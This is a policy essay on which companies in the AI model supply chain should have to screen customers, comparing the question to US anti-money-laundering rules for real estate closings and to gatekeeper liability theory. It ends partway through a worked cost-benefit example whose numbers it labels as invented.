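# Which companies in the AI supply chain should have to screen their customers

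## What customer screening is and how AI access reaches the user

Customer screening means finding out who a buyer is and what the buyer wants a product for, before the first sale and for as long as the customer keeps buying. A money launderer, for example, needs a bank account, so a bank that refuses to open one can stop a crime in which it has no part, and the law requires banks to check customers before accepting them. A company that can prevent someone else's wrongdoing by refusing its service is called a gatekeeper. A legal obligation to check customers and act on the results is called a due diligence duty. The narrower task of establishing and verifying a customer's identity is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check.

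In AI policy, customer screening was first proposed for hardware. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) took up a suggestion from Microsoft and proposed that the US government require compute hosts, the companies that rent out AI chips and servers, to verify their largest customers. They wanted to oversee the training of powerful new models. Screening can also apply to the use of existing models. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes a scheme in which AI companies check the people who use their models. Three or four other businesses may sit between the company that trained a model and its user, and it is far from obvious which company should do the screening.

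Screening has three main aims. The first is to deny help with biological weapons or cyberattacks to people who would use it to cause harm. BlueDot Impact gives the example of a request to find holes in a bank's software, which should get one answer if it comes from a security firm helping the bank close them and another if it comes from an unknown party in North Korea. The second aim is to keep out buyers whom the law or the seller's terms exclude, such as sanctioned parties or companies controlled by a hostile state. The third is to prevent unauthorised distillation.

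Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, chosen for the skills it wants to copy, and trains the weaker model on the answers. The stronger model can also clean the weaker one's training data or grade its attempts at hard problems. Much of this is legitimate, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is over buyers who do it against the seller's terms, often through accounts that hide who they are. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), deals with the cases that benefit a foreign adversary. It relays Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. How much they gained is harder to establish because, as CNAS concedes, a clean test would require training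 the same model twice, with and without the distilled data.

### The parts of a due diligence duty

The US rule for financial institutions is a good template for customer screening because it separates tasks that people tend to run together. *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the rule, lists four: identify the customer, identify the people behind a corporate customer, understand what the relationship is for, and monitor it over time. Acting on the results, by refusing or reporting, is different enough from monitoring to count as a fifth. The rule covers banks, credit unions, mutual funds, and brokers in securities and commodities, but not real-estate professionals.

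Identification is the simplest part of customer screening. Someone who opens a bank account gives a name, date of birth, address and government identification number, and the bank verifies them, usually against a passport or driver's licence. The large AI companies require a similar check only for certain products or in certain situations, so many of their customers never have to take one. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* may require a company's legal name, address and registration number, a description of its intended use, and a physical identity document from the person applying. One person can verify only one account or organisation, and a customer who fails keeps whatever access they already had. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* involves much the same evidence, sometimes with a live selfie. Both companies reject photocopies, which banks may accept when they verify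 the owners of a corporate customer, so the AI companies' checks are not lax by banking standards.

A registered company name tells a bank little about who will benefit from the account. The bank must therefore look for the beneficial owner, the person who in the end owns or controls the company. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) gives two tests. Anyone who holds 25 percent or more of the company counts, whether directly or through other companies, and so does one individual with significant responsibility for running it. That makes between one and five people per customer. In FinCEN's worked example two holding companies stand between the customer and four individuals:

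- Allan holds 30 percent of the customer through Company A, so he counts.
- Betty holds 20 percent through Company A and 16⅔ percent through Company B. Neither stake reaches the threshold, but together they come to 36⅔ percent, so she counts too.
- Carl and Diane hold 16⅔ percent each through Company B, and the bank need not record either of them as an owner.

The rules are stricter about how to calculate ownership than about how to investigate it. FinCEN wants banks to identify the real owners, not "straw men", but it lets the customer name them. The bank doesn't have to investigate the ownership structure itself. It may rely on what the customer's representative says unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. Since February 2026, a bank may also skip identifying the owners again when an existing customer opens another account, unless such facts emerge or its own risk procedures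 call for a new check.

The closest equivalent on the model side is a limit on ownership. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars businesses subject to control from places where the company does not sell, such as China, wherever those businesses operate. This includes any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Anthropic was responding to Chinese firms that had kept their access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. But the list of what an organisation must have ready for Anthropic's verification does not include its owners. A subsidiary could presumably pass that step without disclosing its parent, and Anthropic would have to identify the parent some other way.

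The next step is to ask what the customer will use the service for. A bank asks what an account is for so that it can later spot activity that doesn't fit, such as a bakery that begins wiring large sums abroad. The fullest example from a model developer is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes Claude's safeguards for security professionals. Applicants describe their work and must provide more evidence if it is riskier. A small firm that wants to run authorised attacks on computer systems must show, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certifications, and a recent client reference or similar proof. A firm approved to work on its own systems must apply separately to do such work for clients.

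Monitoring and refusal are harder to separate with a model than with a bank account, because the seller can decide on each request. By default, Anthropic requires everyone in its cyber programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at any time. In a similar programme, Daybreak, OpenAI may block a suspicious request, slow it down or send it to a fallback model without closing the account. The similarity to banking is weakest for reporting. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, while BlueDot Impact lists a report to law enforcement as something a screening scheme for AI companies could include.

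### One request, two routes

The model developer trains a model and sets the terms on which others may use it. Programs send requests to the model and receive answers through an API. The developer may run its own API. It may also let a model-serving cloud, such as Amazon's Bedrock service, run the model and sell access to customers who hold accounts with the cloud. An API reseller buys access and sells it on. Lawful resellers include routing services such as OpenRouter, which offer many companies' models through a single account. An app builder puts a model inside a product and deals with the final user.

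Suppose a student who can program wants help with a chemistry problem. On the short route, the student opens an account with the developer in their own name, adds a payment card and sends the question through the developer's API. The developer may run the model on chips rented from a compute host, but the host bills the developer and has no dealings with the student, so only the developer can check who the student is.

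The student could also type the same question into a study app whose builder buys model access from a reseller, which buys it from a cloud provider.

| Step | Name on the account | Who bills whom |
|---|---|---|
| The student types the question into the app | The student's, or perhaps only an email address | The app builder bills the student, unless the app is free |
| The app sends it to the API reseller | The app builder's | The reseller bills the app builder |
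| The reseller sends it to the model-serving cloud | The reseller's | The cloud bills the reseller |
| The cloud runs the model and returns the answer | No further account for this request | The cloud collects the money and the developer gets its share |

The answer may be word for word the same, but each company in the table knows only its direct customer. If any company has the student's name, it is the app builder. CNAS points out that when a customer uses Claude through Bedrock, the request goes to Amazon Web Services (AWS), not Anthropic.

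Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds made up 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a draft share prospectus that Reuters obtained. Amazon and Google collect the customers' payments and keep about 16 cents of each dollar. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts the share from cloud marketplaces at 48 percent for the first half of 2026.

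When a customer buys access to Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, it isn't settled which company is the seller. Anthropic counts the full price as its own revenue, saying that it sets the price and delivers the service, and treats the cloud provider's share as a marketing cost. OpenAI has reportedly told investors that this inflates Anthropic's figures by billions of dollars. That dispute is about accounting, but a law that required "the seller" to screen customers would raise the same question, because one company sets the price and another sends the bill.

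AWS's *Request access to models* describes a form that Anthropic requires from first-time customers on Bedrock, with fields for company name, website, industry, use cases and intended users. Customers get access as soon as they submit it, which leaves little time for anyone to review the answers first. One of Bedrock's technical entry points does not require the form. The AWS account holder fills in the form, and on the long route that is the reseller. The field for intended users allows only "internal", "external" or "both", so the reseller's form records the student only as an external user.

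A developer can know who its users are even when another company bills them. For example, customers who reach Claude through a cloud can join Anthropic's cyber programme if they open an Anthropic account and link their cloud account to it, and customers of some third-party platforms can do the same. Bedrock customers mostly cannot join for now, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of automated safety flags that the programme normally requires.

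Users can also get access by routes other than these two. A fine-tuning service trains an existing model further on a customer's own data and returns the altered model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a user with enough hardware can run one without going through the developer, a cloud provider or a reseller. If the user rents that hardware, the compute host is the only company left that could screen them. Unauthorised resellers, known as transfer stations, pass on requests through accounts that conceal the real user.

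### Four kinds of signal

The information a company receives determines what it can screen for. CNAS sorts this evidence into four kinds. It developed the categories with distillation in mind, but they also apply to other misuse.

- Prompt signals are what the user asks for and what the model gives back.
- Identity signals show who is asking: the account, its age, the email and billing address, the means of payment, and whether the credentials belong to the person using them.
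- Network signals show where a request comes from, including the internet address, whether that address fits the registered location, and any use of anonymising services.
- Behavioural signals only appear over time. They include the volume of requests, the same template turning up across many accounts, and a sudden switch to a new model on its release.

On the short route, the developer receives nearly all of these signals. On the long route, some may not get past the reseller. The chemistry question still reaches the cloud, because the model needs it to produce an answer. Identity and network origin may go no further than the reseller, which can present its own credentials and internet address in place of the customer's. Behaviour is also harder to track, because the student's requests are mixed with those of the reseller's other customers, and a routing service may spread them over several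 clouds and developers. The reseller holds the records that would connect a request to the account it came from, but CNAS finds that it has no obligation to share them. The developer may see nothing, because AWS promises its customers not to pass their inputs or the model's outputs to the companies whose models it runs.

The three aims of screening require different information, which is a reason to doubt that one company can serve them all. A request for help with a weapon may be recognizable from the prompt, and then whoever runs the model is well placed to stop it. Judging an ambiguous request, like the one from the security firm, requires knowing the user's job, and the app builder may know more about that than the cloud provider does. Keeping out sanctioned or foreign-controlled buyers requires knowing who the customer is and who owns it, so it depends on whoever signs the contract with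 the real customer. Distillation prompts can look like ordinary coding or reasoning questions, so detecting a campaign depends on seeing the pattern across thousands of accounts. If the buyer splits the work between OpenAI's own API, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, each company sees only part of that pattern.

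## Real estate and the gap in anti-money-laundering law

The US has been adding businesses to its anti-money-laundering law for more than fifty years and still has not settled how to treat house sales. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records that would help criminal and tax investigators. It applies to "financial institutions", a term Congress has since extended well beyond finance. The U.S. Code's *Records and Reports on Monetary Instruments Transactions* lists telegraph companies, car dealers, casinos above a certain size, the US Postal Service and "persons involved in real estate closings and settlements". A closing is the last stage of a house sale, when the buyer's money goes to the seller and the deed goes to the buyer, usually through a title or escrow company.

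The Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1988 added real estate closings to the list, which allowed the Treasury to write rules for the people who handle them but did not require it to. The same law created the section on geographic targeting orders, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2000). These orders are temporary reporting rules for a particular area, and they later mattered more for housing than the list did.

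### The temporary exemption

The Patriot Act of 2001 went further and required every business on the list to run an anti-money-laundering programme, with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. The Treasury had no rules ready for many of these trades. In spring 2002 it exempted a group of them, including insurers, travel agencies and closing agents. The law firm Venable (2002) told its clients that the exemption would end by 24 October 2002. Later that year FinCEN deleted the end date, saying that businesses should not have to build programmes while it was still writing the rules for them.

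In April 2003 the Treasury asked the public for information to help it design a rule for real estate closings, and it postponed the duty until it had a final rule, as the American Land Title Association, the trade body for title insurers and closing companies, reported in *Treasury Issues Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Anti-Money Laundering Programs* (2003). Part of the difficulty was that the law did not define "persons involved in real estate closings and settlements", as Kahn pointed out in *Anti-Money Laundering Regulations for Real Estate Deals* (2003). A sale can involve two estate agents, a lender, a title insurer, an escrow company and a lawyer for each side, and the phrase could cover all of them or only the one who hands over the money. The delay would have been reasonable if the rule had followed soon, but FinCEN did not issue a final rule until 2024, and it covered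 only some sales.

### Why a cash purchase escapes

Suppose two companies each buy a million-dollar house. The first takes out a mortgage, and the bank must ask who owns the company, although nobody at the closing has to. The second pays outright. It may be a shell company, which has no business of its own and exists to hold property for somebody else. Without a lender, nobody handling the sale has to ask who that is, and the deed gives only the company's name.

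A "cash" purchase here means one without a mortgage, and the buyer normally pays by wire or cheque. The exempt businesses still had to report payments of more than $10,000 in currency, but a wire transfer doesn't trigger that report. Katten's *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule* notes that debt funds and other private lenders may have no anti-money-laundering duties, so a purchase they finance leaves the same gap as one with no loan.

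The gap is narrower than it sounds, because the second company's money usually comes from a bank account, and the bank has checked the account holder. According to the ruling in *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, a Texas title company made this point when it sued FinCEN over the 2024 rule, and FinCEN did not dispute it. But the buyer's bank mainly sees its own customer send a large sum to a title company. It may never learn which company took the deed, or who owns that company if the account belongs to someone else. If the money comes from abroad, the foreign bank may have checked very little.

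Investigators have trouble reconstructing the sale afterwards. Local offices keep most title records, and FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulations for Residential Real Estate Transfers* (2024) says police may need subpoenas and trips to several jurisdictions just to count the houses a known suspect has bought for cash. The criminal cases it cites involve drug trafficking, sanctions evasion, bribery and health-care fraud.

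### The targeting orders

FinCEN began to close the gap in 2016, using the 1988 power. Its targeting orders required certain title insurers to report companies' cash purchases of homes above a set price in selected metropolitan areas. The orders last at most 180 days each, so FinCEN had to keep renewing them. It also extended them several times to cover new areas and payment methods.

Title insurers were a practical choice because there are few of them and they take part in many sales. ALTA's *Money Laundering & Real Estate* explains that an insurer had to report even if it sold the policy but had no part in the closing. A lawyer could not withhold the client's details by claiming privilege. But it is usually lenders who require title insurance, and a cash buyer has no lender. A buyer who cared enough about secrecy could avoid being reported by going without a policy, buying just below the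 price threshold, or buying in a nearby county where the rule did not apply.

It is hard to say how many buyers moved their purchases to counties outside the orders. Global Financial Integrity, a non-profit that studies illicit money, counted federal money-laundering cases that involved real estate between 2016 and 2021. Nearly 61 percent included at least one property transfer in a county outside the orders. FinCEN cites this as evidence that local orders are not enough, and it is, but it doesn't show that the orders pushed anyone out of the covered counties. Most US counties were never under an order, so many cases would have involved one of them anyway.

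Economists who looked directly at purchases disagree about the orders' effect. Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala, in *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets* (2018), compared sales before and after the first orders and found that cash purchases by companies fell by about 70 percent. Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi, in *The Impact of Beneficial Ownership Transparency on Illicit Purchases of U.S. Property* (2022), studied the orders as they spread to more counties and found little effect on these purchases.

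If the first result is right, many buyers valued anonymity enough to change their behaviour when they were about to lose it. Even then, a fall in company purchases could mean either that launderers stopped buying property or that they bought it in a relative's name. If the second is right, either few of these buyers had anything to hide or the ones who did weren't worried. It is plausible that they weren't worried, because the insurer could take the owner's name from the buyer or the buyer's representative, so someone willing to lie on the form had little reason to stay away. The later study also covered more counties and more years, which is some reason to lean towards it.

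The orders helped investigators. Police forces told FinCEN that they used the reports to open new leads and to support prosecutions and seizures, and they asked for orders in more places. FinCEN also matched the reports against its other records and found that, between 2017 and early 2024, about 42 percent of the reported purchases involved a person or company that had already been the subject of a suspicious activity report, the form banks use to tell the government about dealings they find suspicious. That figure was later central to a lawsuit.

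### The 2024 rule

In August 2024 FinCEN replaced the patchwork with a national rule. It covered any transfer of a home to a company or trust without a loan from a regulated lender, at any price, with exceptions for events such as death and divorce. The rule also answered the question that had been open since 2003, which was who at the closing should be responsible. FinCEN ranked seven roles and gave the duty to the first one on the list that somebody had filled:

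1. the closing or settlement agent named on the settlement statement
2. whoever prepared that statement
3. whoever filed the deed with the public records office
4. the insurer that underwrote the buyer's title policy
5. whoever paid out the largest share of the money
6. whoever evaluated the title
7. whoever drew up the deed

If a shell company buys a house through a title company that acts as closing agent, the title company reports the sale. If there is no closing agent or settlement statement, the duty passes to whoever files the deed, and a buyer can no longer avoid a report by skipping title insurance. The people in these roles can also agree in writing that another of them will report, but they need a separate agreement for each sale. A sale with nobody in any of the seven roles still needs no report. Sales to individuals are also exempt, so a launderer can simply have a friend buy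 the house.

This was much less than the full programme that the Patriot Act had called for. The person reporting had to identify the buyer's beneficial owners, the seller, the property and the payments, but did not have to judge whether the sale looked suspicious or refuse to go ahead with it. The report was due by the end of the month after the closing or 30 days after the closing, whichever was later, so the buyer already owned the house by the deadline.

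Even this lighter duty was a lot of work. The form has 111 fields, according to *What Is Going on with FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Rule?* (Granwell and Titens, 2026). FinCEN expected between 800,000 and 850,000 reports a year from about 173,000 possible reporters, and put the first-year cost at $428 million to $690 million, or very roughly $680 a report. Reporters could rely on information from others unless they knew of facts that cast doubt on it, but the buyer's side had to certify the ownership details in writing.

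The title industry's main complaint, which MLex (2026) quotes from ALTA, is that filers cannot mark a detail as unobtainable on the form, even though title companies "cannot compel third parties" to supply it. ALTA also says that FinCEN "severely underestimated" the costs, but a compliance firm has reported that the burden was far below the government's projection (MLex, *US real estate rule far less burdensome than anticipated, compliance firm says*). Both have an interest in the answer, since title companies would do the work and compliance firms sell help with it.

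The rule took effect on 1 December 2025, but FinCEN did not require reports on sales that closed before 1 March 2026. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down on 19 March, before the first reports were due at the end of April.

### The Texas ruling

In *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent* (2026), a Texas title company challenged what FinCEN required of closing agents. Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas held that neither of the two provisions FinCEN relied on authorized those requirements. The court did not question whether closing agents belonged on the list of financial institutions.

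The first provision lets the Treasury require reports of "any suspicious transaction". FinCEN argued that cash sales to companies and trusts are suspicious as a class. Kernodle accepted that the agency need not assess each sale and that a rule may cover some innocent ones. But he read "suspicious" in its dictionary sense, as tending to arouse the belief that something is wrong, and he didn't think the whole class fit that definition. People avoid mortgages to save on interest and fees, and they put houses in companies to limit their legal risk or their tax. Some criminals do the same, but that proves little because criminals use nearly every kind of transaction.

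He was also unimpressed by the 42 percent figure, because it covered only expensive homes in places that FinCEN had chosen to watch and because banks may file suspicious activity reports out of caution. He could also have objected that there is no comparable figure for buyers with mortgages. If 35 percent of them had also been the subject of a report, 42 percent would be unremarkable, but if only 5 percent had, it would be damning.

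The second provision lets the Treasury require businesses to "maintain appropriate procedures, including the collection and reporting of certain information". FinCEN read this as a separate power to demand reports, but Kernodle read it as a power over procedures only, including procedures for reports that some other provision requires. He compared the wording to a shop's offer of "ice cream, including chocolate and strawberry", where everyone understands chocolate to mean chocolate ice cream. FinCEN's reading would also have made the first provision pointless, since an agency that can demand any report doesn't need a power limited to reports of suspicious transactions.

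Under Kernodle's ruling, FinCEN must show that cash sales are suspicious nationally before it can regulate them nationally as suspicious. Its best tool for gathering that evidence is the targeting order, which is local by design, and Kernodle discounted the evidence from those orders partly because it was local. He also didn't say what percentage of sales would have to be suspicious. But the ruling covers only the two provisions that FinCEN cited. The Patriot Act's requirement of a full compliance programme is still in the statute. FinCEN has avoided imposing that requirement since 2002, but it may have a firmer legal basis than the lighter one FinCEN chose.

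Kernodle vacated the rule nationwide, although a federal judge in Florida had upheld it a month earlier in *Fidelity National Financial v. Bessent*. The Florida judge considered nearly the same arguments but, according to Katten, reached the opposite conclusion on both provisions, finding that suspicion did not have to attach to a particular sale and that FinCEN could rely on what it had learned from the targeting orders. A second Texas court also upheld the rule in February, in *Corley v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, rejecting a different argument, that house sales are a local matter outside the federal government's reach.

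Both sides have appealed their losses. The insurer Fidelity appealed the Florida ruling to the Eleventh Circuit in April 2026 (ALTA, *FinCEN Appeals Ruling Against Residential Real Estate Rule in Texas*). The government appealed the Texas ruling to the Fifth Circuit on 11 May (Adams and Reese, *Notice of Appeal Filed Following Vacatur of FinCEN Residential Real Estate Transfers*, 2026). A fourth case, in Puerto Rico, is on hold until the Fifth Circuit decides. The Eleventh Circuit case was still pending in August, when business groups filed a brief against the rule (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Fidelity National Financial Inc. v. Bessent*, 2026). If the two appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court may choose to resolve the conflict.

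Until then, closing agents have no reports to file. Katten expected FinCEN to go back to targeting orders, but the agency's reporting orders are being challenged in court too. In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit kept a block on a different order, which covers cash transactions near the Mexican border, because FinCEN had probably violated rulemaking requirements when it lowered the reporting threshold (Welsch 2026, *Ninth Circuit upholds block on FinCEN US-Mexico border cash reporting rule*). A national register of company owners would have been another way to find out who owns a shell company. Congress ordered one in the Corporate Transparency Act, but the Treasury has severely cut it back, and nearly two dozen states are suing over the rollback (Law360, *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*).

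### How other countries choose

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets international anti-money-laundering standards, assigns duties outside finance by occupation. Its Recommendation 22 asks countries to require customer due diligence from casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, lawyers, notaries, accountants, and firms that set up companies or trusts. Some of these duties apply only to certain work. A lawyer, for example, has them when handling a property purchase but not when defending a client in court. An estate agent has them whenever a client buys or sells property, even if the buyer doesn't take out a mortgage.

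EU anti-money-laundering law has covered estate agents since a 2001 directive, issued the same year the US Congress passed the Patriot Act. The EU's 2024 regulation, most of which applies from July 2027, has a longer list of "obliged entities", including crypto-asset businesses, crowdfunding platforms, dealers in luxury goods and, from 2029, football agents and professional football clubs.

A list of occupations is easy to understand, and a business can tell in advance whether the list covers it. But lists go out of date, and the American one still includes telegraph companies. FinCEN started from the transaction instead and ranked seven roles to determine who has to report it. This approach works better when different firms can do the same job, but it is harder to follow because a lawyer who draws up a deed has to know who else was involved in the sale.

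### What carries over to AI models

The mortgage lender's position resembles that of a model developer that screens the customers of its own API. Even a thorough check by the developer misses buyers who go through a reseller, just as a bank's check misses buyers who need no loan. Housing data are a poor guide to how many buyers would switch to the unscreened route, an effect known as displacement. The criminal cases show that launderers used that route, but neither the 61 percent figure nor the two purchase studies can establish whether they did so because the other route was screened.

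When a model request passes through several companies, they can make an argument like the Texas title company's about banks. A cloud provider can say that it has checked the reseller, and the reseller can say that it has checked the app builder. Both statements may be true even if nobody has asked who the student making the request is.

Congress put real estate closings on the list of businesses covered by anti-money-laundering law without saying who was "involved" in one, and the Treasury avoided the question for two decades. An AI law that put a duty on "the seller" or "the provider" of a model would risk the same delay, since Anthropic and its cloud partners already divide the seller's work between them. Naming the right companies isn't enough either. In *Flowers*, FinCEN lost even though closing agents were on the list, because the court found no clear power to demand that particular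 report. A regulator that tried to fit AI companies into an older statute would run the same risk. If a legislature exempts some companies while the details are worked out, it should put the end date in the statute so that an agency cannot delete it.

Reporting each transaction would work poorly for AI because model requests are far more frequent than house sales. FinCEN expected fewer than a million reports a year, and a reporting cost of $680 adds little to the price of a home. A single app can send a million model requests in a day, many costing a fraction of a cent. Filing a form for each request would be unworkable, so a duty in AI would have to apply to the account, with automated monitoring of individual requests.

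House sales also leave a public record, and a house cannot be moved. Police can therefore still find the property, and a court can order its forfeiture, even if a report arrives two months after the closing. A model request is recorded only in the logs of the companies that handled it, for as long as they keep them, and the user receives an answer within seconds that cannot be taken back. For the most dangerous requests, reporting alone would come too late, so at least one company in the supply chain would have to be able to refuse them.

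## How to decide which company should screen

Lawyers and economists worked out most of the theory of gatekeepers for accountants, investment banks and internet providers, well before anyone sold access to an AI model. Part of the theory comes from accident law. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar at Yale, argued in 1970 that the law should put responsibility for a harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". If a factory can prevent an injury with a $100 guard on a machine, and the worker could only prevent it by working at half speed, the factory should be responsible for the injury.

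When someone misuses a product on purpose, the cheapest cost avoider is nearly always the wrongdoer. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) gives the example of people who upload fake sex videos. They can refrain at no cost, while a social media company has to pay for software and staff to find the videos. But the law often can't reach the wrongdoer, who may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. In 2020 US prosecutors moved to drop charges against Russian defendants who, they said, had "no exposure to meaningful punishment in the event of a conviction". A Chinese company that distils an American model may be in much the same position.

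Responsibility can then pass to whichever company can prevent the harm at the next lowest cost. That cost must be measured per harm prevented, because a company that can check a customer for ten cents prevents no harm if the check catches nobody, or if the people it refuses buy the same thing elsewhere.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish private parties for failing to withhold their cooperation from wrongdoers. He gave four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full. In plainer words:

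1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty the state can realistically impose will deter it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever else the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Kraakman argues that a company that already wants to stop something may not need a legal duty to do so, even though it looks like the natural one to oblige. For example, CNAS finds that model developers have strong reasons to prevent distillation, since helping a competitor catch up costs them more than they earn from the competitor's requests. A developer hardly needs a legal order to look for distillation, though it might still want legal help, such as permission to share warning signs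 with rivals.

Weapons and cyberattacks are different because the victims are usually strangers to the seller. Customers who feel unsafe can leave or pay more for a safer product, which gives a company a reason to protect them. But a hospital locked out of its computers by an attacker may never have been a customer of the company whose model wrote the attack code. The developer may worry about its reputation, but no sale depends on the hospital's safety. Spier and Van Loo call such victims "involuntary bystanders" and think the case for liability is strongest when they are the ones hurt.

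The third condition is the hardest to meet. A mortgage lender can reliably refuse money launderers and still not meet it, because launderers can buy a house with cash.

Kraakman also distinguished gatekeepers by their roles, which Zittrain summarises. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, a chaperone knows a client well enough to monitor and influence what the client does, and a whistleblower tells the authorities. A cloud provider could act as a bouncer by refusing accounts from sanctioned companies, but would find it much harder to act as a chaperone for a security firm whose work it barely knows. Zittrain has a similar worry about the operators of online bulletin boards, who would have to judge whether everything their users posted was true.

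It matters whether a duty to screen depends on what a company does now or on what it could do, as two early internet cases show. CompuServe escaped liability for an allegedly defamatory newsletter in 1991 because the court believed, wrongly, that it could not screen what its users uploaded. Prodigy lost a similar argument in 1995 because it did screen. Spier and Van Loo object that judging companies by their current practices rewards them for not screening. An AI law that put duties only on companies that already inspect prompts would repeat this mistake. AWS's promise not to show customers' prompts to model developers is likewise a contractual choice that a law could change, although some customers buy from AWS because of it.

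### What strict liability does to honest customers

Under strict liability, a company pays for a harm however careful it was, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if its care fell short of some standard. One advantage of holding gatekeepers strictly liable is that courts don't have to decide how much checking would have been reasonable. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) proposed a version for securities fraud in which gatekeepers would be liable for damages paid by the company that issued the securities, and could not use their diligence as a defense. They could limit their liability only by agreeing in advance to cover a stated percentage of those damages and disclosing that percentage.

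Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, argued that strict liability works badly when the company isn't the wrongdoer, because the company would bear all of the harm its customers cause but receive only part of the value they get from the service. His example is Yale University, which promptly blocked Napster on its network after the band Metallica sued it in April 2000 over students who were sharing music through Napster. Yale gave students free internet access, so it lost no income by blocking Napster. The students bore the loss, including any who had used Napster lawfully.

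The distortion can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company earns $50 from a typical customer and has to pay $1 million whenever a customer turns out to be a wrongdoer. It will expect to lose money on any applicant with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a wrongdoer. If wrongly refusing an honest applicant does $1,000 of damage, refusal is better for society only when that chance is above roughly 1 in 1,000. Applicants between the two thresholds lose access even though society would be better off if the company served them.

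The company could raise its prices instead of refusing people, but that may be no better for honest customers. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, points out that a higher price may "drive out only law-abiding clients". A student with a chemistry question may not pay an extra $100 for an account, but someone who expects to extort $1 million from a hospital will.

How much of this applies to AI depends on how the company makes its money. Hamdani's 2002 article contrasts Yale with auction sites, which take a percentage of each sale and so lose money whenever they remove an honest seller. A developer that charges for each request is more like an auction site. But its revenue is less than the service is worth to the customer. And if it is short of chips, it can sell the freed capacity to somebody else, so refusing a small customer may cost it almost nothing.

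Spier and Van Loo would correct the distortion by reducing the damages. In one of their examples, some content is worth 15 to users, brings the platform 30 in revenue and causes 40 in harm to others. The total benefit of 45 slightly exceeds the harm, but a platform that has to pay the full 40 will remove the content to avoid a loss of 10. If the court subtracts the users' benefit and sets damages at 25, the platform will keep it. This rule would be hard to apply in practice, because a court would have to put a value on everything the users gained.

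Hamdani offers three other remedies. Lawmakers could keep strict liability but reduce the penalties, which he thinks works only where the company loses money on each customer it turns away. They could regulate the contract between company and customer so that the two can settle the matter themselves. Or the state could decide how much checking is enough, either in advance by regulation or afterwards through a negligence rule. A due diligence duty is a version of this last approach. It reduces the pressure to refuse everyone who looks slightly risky, because a company that has done the required checks has met its duty. But the government then has to work out which checks are worth requiring and which companies should do them.

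### Five questions for each company

These theories suggest five questions to ask about any company in the AI supply chain.

1. What can it see? This includes information it could collect with reasonable changes to its systems and contracts.
2. What can it stop? Some companies can block a single request, while others can only close an account. Egan and Heim point out that a compute host can cut a customer off at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.
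3. Does it gain or lose by acting? Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists among the known flaws of gatekeeping that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they monitor. The same is true of a routing service that earns more when it handles more requests.
4. What does a check cost? The cost includes the harm to honest customers who fail it. Some checks are cheap because the company already has the data. Compute hosts, for example, count each customer's chip-hours in order to send a bill.
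5. How easily can a refused buyer go round it? The answer is the rate of displacement, or the share of refused wrongdoers who obtain the same thing by another route.

Nobody has measured displacement for AI models, but there is some evidence about organised buyers. CNAS describes networks of fraudulent accounts whose operators immediately replace any account that a developer closes. CloseAI, a Chinese reseller of access to American models, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. Closing accounts one at a time evidently doesn't stop such a business, although it must raise its costs and perhaps its prices. A teenager who wants help with malware may have no such supplier and may give up after the first refusal. Displacement can therefore differ greatly between wrongdoers who fail the same check.

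### A worked example

A simple model shows how the answers combine. It is only an illustration, and every number in it is invented.

Benefit = N·q·r·(1−s)·H

Cost = N·c + N·(1−q)·f·L

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Applicants | 1,000,000 |
| q | Share of applicants who are wrongdoers | 0.0001 |
| r | Share of wrongdoers the check catches | 0.6 |
| s | Displacement | 0.5 |
| H | Harm per wrongdoer | $1 million |
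| c | Cost of each check | $2 |
| f | Share of honest applicants wrongly refused | 0.005 |
| L | Loss from each wrongful refusal | $1,000 |

Of the million applicants, 100 are wrongdoers. The company catches and refuses 60 of them, but 30 of those get the same help elsewhere. The check therefore prevents the $30 million of harm that the other 30 would have done.

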